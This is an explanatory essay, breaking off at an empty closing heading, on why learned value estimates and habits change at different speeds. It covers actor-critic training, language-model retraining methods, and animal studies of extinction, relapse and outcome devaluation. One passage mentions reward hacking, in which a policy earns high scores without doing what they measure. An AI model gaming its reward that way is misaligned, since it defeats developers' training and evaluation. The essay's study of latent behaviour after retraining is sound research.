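# How quickly learned value estimates and learned habits change, and why the gap matters for retraining

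## Values, habits and the two parts of a learning agent

A learning agent, whether an animal or a computer program, can store what it expects to be good separately from what it tends to do. Psychologists distinguish evaluations from habits. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward, similarly distinguish value estimates from a policy for choosing actions. The two can change at different speeds, and if the habit or policy changes more slowly, the agent may keep doing something it no longer rates highly.

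In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 people at a campus cinema boxes of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, then weighed the boxes after 15 minutes of film trailers. People disliked the stale popcorn (2.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.5 for the fresh), and those who regularly ate popcorn at the cinema disliked it as much as everyone else. People with a weak popcorn habit ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when it was stale. The regulars ate roughly 63 percent of the box, with an estimated reduction of only about 10 points for stale popcorn, and the sample was too small to show whether this was a modest real reduction or none at all. The study illustrates the effect of habit well, but it is moderate evidence because of that uncertainty and because participants reported their own habit strength, so regulars may have differed from the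 rest in other ways.

AI developers face a similar problem. When a system does something unwanted, they can change whatever scores the behaviour or train the behaviour directly. If they do only one, the old behaviour might remain and could return. Experiments on animals and people suggest what to look for, but they cannot establish whether this happens in software, which stores and updates what it learns differently.

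### Reward, value and policy

Reward is a number the agent receives after an action that measures how good the immediate result was. A value estimate is a learned prediction of how much future reward follows from a situation or an action. A situation that gives no immediate reward can still have a high value if it regularly leads to rewarding ones. The policy, also called the actor, maps situations to actions, usually by giving each available action a probability. The critic learns value estimates and uses them to train the policy. Each part has a learning rate, a number that sets how much it changes in response to a given error.

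Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines the value of a state as the return an agent can expect from that state while following a fixed policy. Retraining the policy therefore makes the critic's value estimates out of date, even if the rewards have not changed.

Some agents have no such gap because they look up the value estimate of each action and take the highest, so a change in the estimates changes their behaviour at the next step. An actor-critic agent instead chooses actions from its policy alone and uses value estimates only during training. In that respect its policy resembles a habit, an action that a situation triggers through past repetition, regardless of the outcome's current value. The resemblance is partial because a language model's policy may generate pages of reasoning about consequences before it acts, unlike a habit.

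### One update, step by step

Say the agent is in situation s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The agent first computes a prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the current value estimate, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. δ is positive when things go better than the critic predicted and negative when they go worse.

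The critic then moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards what happened, with α_c as its learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α_c δ

The same error drives the policy. In a simple case the policy holds one preference number h for each action and turns these into probabilities π by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. With learning rate α_p, the preference for the action just taken changes by

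h(s,a) ← h(s,a) + α_p δ (1 − π(a|s))

and the preference for every other action b moves the opposite way, by α_p δ π(b|s). In a neural network the general rule is that each parameter moves by α_p δ times the gradient of the logarithm of π(a|s), which is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable.

An agent has long been rewarded for pressing a lever. Its value estimate for standing at the lever is 10. Its preferences are 3 for pressing and 0 for waiting, so it presses with probability 95.26 percent. Then the outcome gets worse, and a press now brings a reward of 1 and leads to a situation worth 5. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 4.5 − 10 = −4.5. A critic with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate from 10 to 9.55. A policy with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the preference for pressing by about 0.002 and raises the preference for waiting by the same amount, so the probability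 of pressing falls from 95.26 to 95.24 percent.

The tenfold difference in learning rates accounts for some of that lag, but more of it comes from the factor 1 − π, which is tiny when an action is nearly certain. If the agent had been equally likely to press or wait, the same error and policy learning rate would have lowered the probability of pressing from 50 to about 48.9 percent, a drop nearly sixty times as large. A well-practised action in this kind of policy is therefore slow to change at first, whatever the critic does.

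After many more presses, the value estimate settles near 5.5. A press then produces hardly any error because the critic now predicts the poor outcome, and most of the policy's learning comes from the rare occasions when the agent waits and receives the reward for waiting. An accurate critic does not remove the old action unless the agent also tries an alternative and does better with it.

Designers usually let the critic learn faster so that it can keep up with a slowly changing policy, although Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, proved that the reverse order can also converge. The convention carries over to language models. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, used the default settings of a common training library, which put the critic's learning rate at ten times the policy's. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout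 Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, updated the critic twice for every policy update. When they cut this to once, results got worse, and they concluded that the critic could no longer track the policy's rapid shifts. A learning rate sets the size of a step in a network's parameters, and a small step can change behaviour a great deal or hardly at all, so a tenfold gap in learning rates doesn't mean that behaviour lags tenfold behind values.

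### Three things called an evaluator

In a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. "Evaluator" can refer to any of three learned things.

A critic forecasts how an attempt will turn out. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one on mathematics problems. Its output approximates the probability that a half-written solution will end in the right answer. The critic ranked attempts at the same problem little better than chance when it saw only their openings. It ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 84 percent of the time after 4,096 tokens.

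Developers train a reward model on human or AI judgements of outputs, then use its scores as reward. It usually scores a finished answer, but a variant called a process reward model scores the individual steps written so far. This still differs from a critic, which forecasts how the answer will end. A reward model doesn't produce the text that users see, so correcting it doesn't change behaviour until someone trains the policy on the new scores.

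A language model acting as a judge is a general-purpose model that reads an output, along with instructions or a marking scheme, and returns a verdict. Developers can change its standards by rewriting the instructions, without any training. The verdict can affect the policy if developers use it as a reward or to select training examples, but not if they only report it as a test result.

The roles can overlap. Li and colleagues froze their critic and made it the only source of reward for further training of the policy. Training on the raw scores failed because the critic gave long answers lower scores even when they were correct, and the policy stopped reasoning altogether. After the researchers corrected for length and reduced each score to pass or fail, the policy performed as well as one trained on checked answers. The overlap is complete when a single model both answers questions and judges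 the answers, and retraining it in one role may well change its behavior in the other.

Developers usually discard the critic when training ends, as Qi and colleagues point out, and release only the policy. The actor-critic picture, with its separate stores for values and habits, therefore describes a language model in training better than one in use.

### How developers retrain a language model

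Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a smaller or more specific set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable. The method uses no reward or value estimate, so it changes the policy directly. It often comes before training with rewards. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on worked mathematics solutions that mixed reasoning with computer code, then used the result to initialize both the policy and the critic. The two therefore started with the same learned contents and diverged only during later training.

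Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing outputs. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce outputs that score well, typically with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), early work applied this method to continuing and summarising text. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy moves in each update. Such a PPO run contains two learned evaluators, the reward model and the critic. If developers replace the reward model halfway through, the critic keeps predicting the old scores until further training adjusts it to the new ones.

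Many current methods have no learned critic. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer's advantage, the number that takes the place of δ in the policy's update, is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The mean reward replaces the critic's estimate of the expected reward, but the program calculates it afresh for each prompt and then discards it.

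The reward need not come from a learned model either. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1-Zero* with GRPO, using fixed rules that checked answers for accuracy and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers avoided a neural reward model because they had found that it may lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. A system trained this way has no learned evaluator to retrain. Its developers can change the rules and train the policy again, but any expectations about reward that the system formed are in the policy's own parameters.

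Although Li and colleagues describe recent reasoning systems as trained without a value network, critics are still in use. The method of Hou and colleagues, which includes a critic, was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The question about two stores therefore depends on the system. In a system with a critic, it concerns two networks that learn together, while in one with a reward model or a judge, it concerns a policy and an outside source of scores. If fixed rules determine the rewards, the question is how thoroughly new rewards can overwrite an old policy.

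### Erased, suppressed or bound to a context

If an old behaviour no longer appears in ordinary tests after retraining, it may be erased, suppressed or context-bound. If it is erased, nothing specific to it remains in the agent. If it is suppressed, the agent still has what it needs to produce the behaviour, but something learned later overrides it. If it is context-bound, the agent still produces it in some situations that the tests missed.

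The popcorn study includes a case where the habit depended on context. Neal and colleagues gave the same fresh or stale popcorn to another 60 people, who watched music videos in a campus meeting room. There, people with a strong cinema habit ate about 23 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. A researcher who tested them only in the meeting room would have concluded that they ate according to taste and had little or no habit. In a second experiment, everyone ate in the cinema, but half had to use their non-dominant hand. In that half, people with a strong habit again ate less of the stale popcorn, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

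A tester can check whether a behaviour is context-bound by changing only the situation. The tester turns learning off, or keeps the test too short for learning to occur, and tries settings similar to those in which the agent first acquired the behaviour. If the behaviour appears, the agent already had it before the test.

Suppression is harder to detect, because the behaviour may be absent from every setting the tester tries. To check for it, the tester gives the agent a little of the original training and gives the same amount to a comparison agent that never had the behaviour. If the first agent recovers the behaviour much sooner, some of the original learning had survived. A return without retraining, after a delay or once the newer behaviour is no longer rewarded, is also evidence of this. Animal researchers have catalogued several such forms of relapse in responses that had faded when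 their reward stopped. Behaviour is latent if it is missing from ordinary tests but returns with far less training, or a smaller change of context, than learning it anew would need, whether suppression or context is hiding it.

The evidence for erasure is that no tested setting brings the behaviour out and that relearning it takes as long as it does in the comparison agent. This can't prove erasure, since there is always another setting to try. The choice of comparison agent also matters. A language model that has lost its knowledge of some branch of chemistry may relearn it quickly just because it is good at chemistry, so the fair comparison is a model with the same general training that never saw that branch.

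## Extinguished responses that return in animals

For about a century, psychologists have studied how suppressed behaviour returns. They have mostly used extinction, the decline of a learned response when the outcome that trained it no longer follows. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone that ends in a mild foot shock, and after a few pairings it freezes when the tone starts. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock until the freezing fades, changes one thing, such as the time or the place, and plays the tone again to see whether the freezing returns. In the other common version, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then leaves the lever in place but stops giving food for presses.

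In the fear version, the shock comes whatever the rat does, so the rat mainly learns a prediction, which is closer to a value estimate than to a policy. Lever pressing involves both a value estimate and a policy, and either could explain its return. If a prediction can survive extinction, old behaviour may come back even in an agent with no slow-changing habits.

### Time, place and reminders

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed. Pavlov's dogs had learned to salivate to a metronome that preceded food. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) recounts that after extinction, a break of minutes to hours was enough to bring the salivation back. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) describes a later experiment by Quirk, who conditioned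 fear in rats, extinguished it, and then tested separate groups after 0 to 14 days in their home cages. The rats showed more fear after longer delays. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* also reports that fear returned with time, based on tests at 7, 14, 21 and 28 days with only six to nine rats in each group.

Recovery varies more in people. In *Selective maintenance of negative memories as a mechanism of spontaneous recovery*, Berwian, Pisupati and colleagues showed 213 people a picture followed by a scream half the time, then showed it without the scream. After a different task of about 15 minutes, 127 of them expected the scream after that picture noticeably more than they had at the end of extinction, but their expectation did not rise for a comparison picture. Another 56 showed no rise for either picture. Participants rated how much they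 expected the scream, which may not match their fear. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* covers one study in which much more fear returned after a week than on the same day, and others that found no return after 48 hours.

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response outside the context in which it was extinguished. In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested what pigeons treat as a context. Seven pigeons moved freely around a cross-shaped arena with touchscreens in each arm. At one screen, with a white background, each bird learned which of two new pictures to peck for food. Extinction took place at a screen in another arm, with a coloured background. One minute later, too soon for much spontaneous recovery, the researchers restored either the original location or the white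 background, but not both. Pecks still earned no food. The birds pecked the formerly rewarded picture an average of 14.17 times with the white background restored and 7.03 times with the original location restored.

The researchers had expected the large, constant surroundings to matter more than the colour of a small screen. In a second experiment, they showed the extinction colour only on the screen that started each trial, removing it a second before the pictures appeared. Restoring the background now produced no renewal. They concluded that animals learn which stimuli to treat as context, and are more likely to treat a stimulus this way if it is present when they choose and see the result. The evidence is good but not conclusive. All seven birds did the experiments in the same order, and renewal shrank with repetition, so practice may explain part of the drop.

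Paskewitz and colleagues note that renewal also occurs when conditioning, extinction and testing take place in three different settings, which suggests that leaving the extinction setting is enough, without a return to the original one. Renewal tends to be weaker, and sometimes doesn't appear, when conditioning and extinction share a setting and only the test takes place elsewhere. *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice* found no renewal in pigeons that went through repeated extinction.

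Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after an animal encounters the original outcome again by itself. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, describe an experiment by Gershman and colleagues in which rats received three pairings of tone and shock, then 24 tones without shock the next day. A day later, they received two shocks without a tone. When they heard the tone again the following day, their fear had returned. Reinstatement also occurs outside fear learning. Anselme and Güntürkün cite rats that had stopped responding for cocaine and began again after a single injection.

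A cue that accompanied the reward may also bring back an extinguished response. The rats in *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking* had learned to press a lever for food pellets and a light. After six extinction sessions, the rats were shown the light once at the start of a test, and their pressing rose again. This is weaker evidence about reminders because each press during the test also switched on the light, which the rats may have found rewarding.

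### Faster relearning

Rapid reacquisition is the quick return of an extinguished response when the original training resumes. It is a form of savings, in which relearning takes less time than the original learning. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, Siegel, Taylor and colleagues (2015) trained mice to close an eye in response to a blue light that came on 0.3 seconds before a puff of air. Those that learned needed 5 to 12 daily sessions to respond on more than half the trials. Nine of them were then shown the light without the puff for three days, and by the third day they responded on 0 to 5 percent of trials. When the puffs resumed, all nine were again responding on more than half the trials within one to three sessions.

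Much of the original learning had survived, although a test on the third day of extinction would have found almost no responses. How much it helped the mice relearn faster is less certain, because the experiment had no comparison group with equal experience of the apparatus but no earlier pairing of light and air. Some of their speed may have come from general familiarity with the task.

Relearning can be gradual or incomplete. In *Prefrontal Single-Neuron Responses after Changes in Task Contingencies during Trace Eyeblink Conditioning*, rabbits went through weekly cycles of training, extinction and retraining. They responded on 93.2 percent of trials before extinction, 21.8 percent during it and 67.7 percent during retraining. They performed worse in retraining during the first three or four cycles.

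### When the replacement stops paying

Resurgence is the return of an earlier response when the response that replaced it stops being rewarded. Experiments on it have three phases, which Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, ran with 49 rats and two levers:

1. For 25 daily sessions, pressing lever 1 earned food pellets at unpredictable intervals averaging 10 seconds. The rats came to press it about 47 times a minute.
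2. For 13 sessions, lever 1 earned nothing. Rats in one group could earn pellets from lever 2 throughout, on the same schedule as before, and they almost stopped pressing lever 1.
3. For seven sessions, neither lever earned anything. In the first of these, that group's pressing on lever 1 rose significantly, although it had gone unrewarded since the end of the first phase.

In the other groups' second phase, sessions with food for lever 2 alternated with sessions without it. When the sessions without food lasted 30 minutes, as long as those with food, the rats showed no significant resurgence later. Resurgence was reduced when the sessions without food lasted 15 minutes, but when they lasted 5 minutes it did not differ reliably from that of rats that had always been able to earn food. Alternating the sessions did not increase total presses on lever 1 during the second phase. The rats seem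 to have learned that losing food from lever 2 did not mean lever 1 was worth trying again.

Shahan and colleagues explain resurgence as a change in relative value. In their model, the rate of pressing lever 1 is

B₁ = k V₁ ÷ (V₁ + d₁V₂ + d₀/A)

V₁ and V₂ are averages of the reward each lever has produced, with recent sessions counting most, and k converts the result into presses per minute. A is the overall motivating effect of the two values. d₁ grows as the rat learns that food from lever 2 means none from lever 1, and d₀ grows as it learns that no food from lever 2 means none from either. When lever 2 stops delivering food, V₂ falls quickly, while V₁ depends on older sessions and hardly changes. If V₁ stays at 1 while V₂ falls from 9 to 3, lever 1's share of the total value rises from 10 to 25 percent. Sessions without food raise d₀, which counteracts that rise.

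The model accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the rats' pressing, but the researchers adjusted five parameters to match the same data, so other explanations could fit as well.

*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an experiment by Diaz and colleagues, who trained rats to press the middle lever in a row of seven, then rewarded them for pulling a chain instead. When pulling the chain no longer earned a reward, the rats went back to the levers and spread their presses across the row much as they had in training. This is evidence against the idea that a frustrated animal simply tries everything. However, the pigeons in *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice* began to choose an alternative in their first extinction session, before any earlier response had been extinguished, so not every new action during extinction is an old one returning.

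Clinicians treat dangerous behaviour by rewarding a safer alternative, then usually make the reward less frequent. According to *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, applied studies have documented resurgence, the return of the dangerous behaviour, in as many as 76 percent of cases when the reward was made less frequent.

### Extinction as unlearning

The standard mathematical account of conditioning, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, gives each stimulus a weight, w, for how strongly it predicts the outcome. The animal's prediction, ŷ, is the sum of the weights of all the stimuli present. After each trial, every stimulus that was present changes its weight by

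w ← w + λ(y − ŷ)

where y is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it did not, and λ is the learning rate. This is the critic's update from the previous section without the term for future reward.

Suppose the tone is the only stimulus, λ is 0.3, and the tone's weight starts at 0. Three pairings with shock raise the weight to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66. Each tone without shock then removes 30 percent of the remaining weight, so it falls to 0.46, 0.32 and 0.23, and after 24 tones without shock it is practically back to its starting value of 0. The equation has no term for elapsed time or place, so it predicts no spontaneous recovery and no renewal. It also predicts no rapid reacquisition, because retraining would again raise the weight to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66.

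Paskewitz and colleagues point out that this familiar objection applies only to a version of the model that leaves out the surroundings, which Rescorla and Wagner had included. If the box where extinction takes place also has a weight, part of the learning goes to that weight. The calculation below starts from the same three pairings, and the rat is then moved to a new box for extinction.

| Tones without shock | Tone as the only stimulus: prediction | Tone plus new box: tone's weight | Tone plus new box: box's weight | Tone plus new box: prediction |
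|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.38 | −0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.00 |

When the box is included as a cue, fear disappears sooner but the tone keeps half its weight. The box becomes a safety signal whose negative weight cancels the tone's remaining weight, so no error is left to drive further unlearning. If the experimenter plays the tone in a third box, the prediction returns to 0.33, which is renewal. In the model of Paskewitz and colleagues, a prediction can't fall below zero, so one shock without the tone in the extinction box produces an error of 1 and raises the box's weight from −0.33 to −0.03. The next tone in that box produces a prediction of 0.30, which is reinstatement. A lone shock elsewhere doesn't change the extinction box's weight, which fits the finding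 that lone shocks restore fear best when given in the place where the test will occur.

### What protects the old association

The version with a box still doesn't explain why fear would return with time alone. To account for this, Paskewitz and colleagues assume that negative weights fade while positive ones last. At each step a negative weight loses a fixed fraction of its size, which they set at 0.002. After 1,000 steps, the box's weight in the example would shrink from −0.33 to about −0.04, and the prediction for the tone would recover to 0.28. Researchers who study arm movements explain a similar recovery with two memories that learn and fade at different speeds. Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Hendersen in which animals learned that one cue predicted shock and another signalled safety. After 35 days the danger cue was as frightening as after one day, but the safety cue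 had lost some of its calming effect.

Decay of inhibition also implies that a delay should restore fear in the extinction box, where there is a safety signal to fade, but add little in a different box, where that signal was already absent. Paskewitz and colleagues believed no one had tested this. In the example, waiting would raise the prediction from 0 to 0.28 in the extinction box and leave it at 0.33 elsewhere. However, the account is known to fail when two cues are extinguished at different times and then presented in one test. The cue extinguished earlier recovers more, whereas a fading safety signal from a shared box would affect both equally.

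Mark Bouton treats extinction as the formation of a second memory. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) summarises his view that the tone becomes ambiguous because it has meant both shock and safety, and that the context determines which meaning the animal recalls. The safety memory is tied closely to the place where it formed, while the shock memory carries over to new places. Bouton counts the passage of time as a change of context, which makes spontaneous recovery a kind of renewal. On this view, an object that was present during extinction should help to recall the safety memory elsewhere, and the paper reports promising results with such objects in laboratories and clinics.

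Experimenters extinguished one cue in one box and a second cue in another, then tested each cue in the other box. The animals showed more fear after the swap, although both boxes had been equally safe. If a box only added a general safety signal, it should have protected equally against both cues, so the result supports Bouton's view that the box selects the meaning of a particular cue. The Rescorla-Wagner model can reproduce the result if it gives each combination of cue and box its own weight, but it then predicts faster extinction after any change of box, which experiments have only partly confirmed.

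Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007), in *Reconciling Reinforcement Learning Models With Behavioral Extinction and Renewal*, model the loss and return of extinguished responses with two processes. One learns the values of actions in each situation, much as a critic does. The other identifies which situation the agent is in. When expected rewards repeatedly fail to arrive, the second process classifies the situation as new, and the agent starts learning fresh values for it. The old values survive because they are no longer updated. They control behaviour again when familiar cues, or the reward itself, lead the agent to recognise the old situation.

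This account predicts that an agent can relapse by misidentifying its situation and acting on the wrong set of values, even when each set is accurate for its own situation. Inspecting the values alone could therefore miss the problem. Redish and colleagues used the account to explain how gamblers who treat losses as a different kind of situation from wins can keep losing without lowering the value they learned from winning.

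A program can link extinction to context without a process built to do so. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a simulated animal, controlled by a deep neural network, that learned a response in one context and extinguished it in another. The response returned when the animal went back to the first context, an effect called renewal, although no one had told the animal that the context had changed. Renewal disappeared without experience replay, in which a network trains again on stored past experiences.

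Hidden-cause accounts turn the recognition of situations into a calculation of probabilities. The animal assumes that something it can't observe is producing what it sees, and asks whether this is a cause it has met before or a new one. In the version that Song and colleagues use, the probability of each cause is proportional to

prior × P(tone | cause) × P(shock or no shock | cause)

The prior for an old cause grows with the number of trials the animal has assigned to it, with recent trials counting most, and never falls below 0.1. The prior for a new cause is 0.2. The Rescorla-Wagner rule then updates only the predictions of the cause that seems active.

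With the model's settings, three pairings of tone and shock create a "dangerous" cause that predicts a shock with probability 0.79 and a tone with probability 0.74. A new cause starts at 0.05 for shock and 0.5 for tone. Suppose a day passes, the old cause's prior fades to its floor of 0.1, and a tone comes without a shock. The old cause then scores 0.1 × 0.74 × 0.21, or about 0.016, and a new cause, with a prior of 0.2, scores 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.095. The animal should be about 86 percent confident that a new cause is active. From then on it learns mostly about the new cause, so the old one still predicts shock. A lone shock makes the old cause seem active again, and a long delay leaves both about equally likely.

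The distinctive prediction is that extinction weakens the old association more when shocks stop gradually than when they stop abruptly. Gershman and colleagues tested this by giving some rats a shock on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 of the 24 extinction tones, so that shocks became rarer. In the calculation above, a shock on the first tone would have put the old cause at 92 percent. These rats later showed less spontaneous recovery and less reinstatement than rats that had standard extinction. A third group received the same number of shocks, but closer and closer together before they stopped, and their fear returned. The two groups that received shocks differed only in the order of events, so the result is hard to attribute to the extra shocks themselves.

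The gradual-extinction experiment doesn't establish that animals infer hidden causes. The original hidden-cause model inspired the experiment but failed to reproduce the difference between the two gradual schedules. Song and colleagues reproduced it by adding assumptions, including that between sessions rats settle on the most likely history and forget their uncertainty about it. Their model matched the order of the groups but not how much they froze. Paskewitz and colleagues also simulated the reduced spontaneous recovery after gradual extinction without hidden causes, by letting attention shift between the tone and the box.

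Berwian and colleagues compared several explanations by fitting them to each person's expectations of the scream. Their preferred model combined hidden causes with selective maintenance, the idea that memories of bad events resist fading, perhaps because people replay them. Only that model captured the average amount of recovery, but it fit reliably better than ordinary forgetting for just 62 of the 213 people. They acknowledged that their data could not distinguish this model from Paskewitz and colleagues' proposal that safety memories fade faster.

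### How much extinction erases

The accounts disagree about how much of the original association survives extinction. If an animal assigns every extinction trial to a new cause, the association stays intact. In the Rescorla-Wagner calculation that includes the box, half of it is lost. Barad concluded in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?* that extinction involves both.

If extinction partly erases the original learning, procedures that weaken the safety signal should erase more of it. When the animal is moved to a new box midway, the old box no longer cancels the tone's remaining weight, so the tone again produces a large error and loses more weight. In the example, extinction in each box halves the remaining weight, so three boxes would reduce it from 0.66 to 0.08. Animals that had extinction in three contexts did show less fear in a new context than animals that had it in only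 one. The model also predicts that presenting two extinguished cues together will reduce later recovery, because their remaining weights add up to more than the box can cancel, and experiments found this reduction.

A weaker return of the response is only indirect evidence of erasure, because stronger suppression would have the same effect. Combining three extinguished cues protected less well than combining two, the opposite of what the model predicts. Slower relearning would be better evidence of erasure, and shocks given alone during extinction did slow the return of fear when training resumed. But they also slowed learning about a new cue, so the effect wasn't specific to the old association. These behavioural results are compatible with partial erasure but don't establish it. Some researchers have tried to alter the original memory more directly by prompting its recall shortly before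 extinction.

### Why animals try again

Anselme and Güntürkün argue that relapse looks like a failure only in a laboratory, where the experimenter ensures that the reward will not return, whereas food in the wild often does. Bumblebees, elephants and many other animals leave an empty feeding site and return later, and hummingbirds time their visits to the rate at which flowers refill. Spontaneous recovery would similarly lead an animal to recheck an old source, which takes little effort and may yield a lot of food. Finding a single item of food can mean that more is nearby, which would make reinstatement useful. Resurgence resembles a forager going back to other foods when its current one runs out.

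Extinction in the laboratory resembles foraging in the wild reasonably well in its details. Rats still show spontaneous recovery after more than a hundred rounds of extinction, but each recovery is weaker than the last, much as predators spend less and less time in places where their catches keep declining. The parallel is weakest for renewal. Experimenters move animals between arbitrary settings, whereas a wild animal usually moves itself, and the things that stop it feeding, such as nightfall or a predator, already mean something to it. Anselme and Güntürkün acknowledge that the evidence for renewal in nature is less clear.

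Their argument is about why evolution would favour relapse, and it fits any of the accounts of how the old response survives. It also limits what we can infer about software from these experiments, because a trained program has no evolutionary history of returning to places where food grows back, and so no inherited reason to retry an old behaviour after a delay. The program could still keep old associations intact if it learned from retraining only that the new situation was different.

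## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

Extinction changes what an action produces, so an animal learns about the change while performing the action, and its values and habits may change together. Outcome devaluation separates them. The experimenter makes the food unwanted while the animal is away from the lever, then tests whether it still presses. An animal that presses because it expects food it wants should press less right away, while one that presses out of habit should carry on.

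### Spoiling the food

A rat that falls ill after eating a food will avoid that food afterwards. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then made the experimental group averse to the food it had pressed for and the control group averse to the free food. When they tested the rats with the lever present but no food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group, both in an experiment that presented the foods on separate days and in a second that alternated them within each session.

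Both groups had acquired an aversion, so the difference in pressing must have come from which food each group had learned to avoid. Reacquisition tests afterwards confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The test also had to be run without food. If presses had still produced pellets, the rats could have stopped just because something unpleasant now followed each press. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

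The 1981 experiments therefore showed that rats can act according to how much they want the outcome. In a study published the following year, Adams varied the amount of training and found that more training produced habits. After devaluation, rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than rats whose food had not been devalued, but rats trained with 500 showed no such drop.

A habit of this kind can weaken quickly once the food returns. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats pressed equally often in the unrewarded test whether or not the experimenters had made them averse to their sucrose pellets. When presses produced pellets again, the averse rats pressed less than the others. The devaluation test measures what an animal does before it experiences the new consequences of its action, and the insensitivity found in the test may disappear once the animal has experienced them.

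### Slow values or repeated actions

One explanation for the overtrained rats comes from reinforcement learning. As *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes it, the agent stores a long-run value for each action in each situation and chooses by those values, without working out what the action would bring now. Researchers call this model-free learning because the agent uses no model of consequences. After each reward R, the stored value Q of action a changes by

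Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(R − Q(a))

where α is the learning rate. Q sums up past rewards but holds no record of which food they were, so a rat's new dislike of the pellets does not change it. Q falls only after the rat presses and gets something worse. On this account a habit is itself a value estimate, one that has gone out of date.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed instead that habits contain no values at all and grow through repetition alone. Collingwood (2025) gives their reasons in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*. One is that animals with strong habits resist changing their behavior when experimenters reverse the link between pressing and food, for example by delaying the food whenever the animal presses. An animal relying on stored values should learn that not pressing now works better. Another is that measures of model-free learning have not correlated with habit strength.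 *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* adds that model-free learning depends entirely on reward, whereas habits are defined by their independence from the outcome. This last objection is partly about definitions. The resistance to a reversed link is better evidence, but an animal relying on stored values would also resist for a while if its learning rate were low enough, so a short test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

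In the value-free model, each action has a habit strength H, which changes on every trial by

H(a) ← H(a) + α_h (x(a) − H(a))

where x(a) is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for every other action. The term in brackets is the action prediction error, the gap between what the agent did and how strongly the habit predicted it. Reward appears nowhere in the rule. Over time, H settles near the proportion of recent trials on which the agent took the action.

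A second, goal-directed part learns values:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α_q (R − Q(a))

Collingwood uses this simplified form. The original keeps a separate expectation for each type of reward, so the value of pressing can change with the animal's needs.

The model then combines the two into an overall drive D towards each action, and turns the drives into probabilities with the same exponential rule that an actor-critic policy uses for its preferences:

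D(a) = w β_h H(a) + (1 − w) β_q Q(a)

The constants β_h and β_q set how strongly each part counts. The weight w runs from 0, which gives full control to the values, to 1, which gives it to the habits:

w = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(w_g g − w_h h − w_0))

Here w_g, w_h and w_0 are constants, h measures how unequal the habit strengths are, and g is the standard deviation of the action values, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. If pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, an agent that does each half the time has a g of 0.5. An agent that presses 99 percent of the time has a g of only about 0.10, because it rarely waits. Practice therefore shifts control to the habit both by raising h and by lowering g.

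*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same habit rule but without w. In its model, a strong habit gives an action a head start in the race to be chosen. After 40 training trials, simulated agents cut their pressing sharply when the food lost its value. After 240 trials, they pressed almost as much as agents whose food had kept its value. When two levers earned two different foods, even long training left each habit at a strength of about 0.5, and the agents switched to the lever whose food had kept its value. Real rats with two levers also stay sensitive to devaluation after long training. These results don't rule out stored values, because models that use them also reproduce the basic effect of overtraining.

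### The gap in numbers

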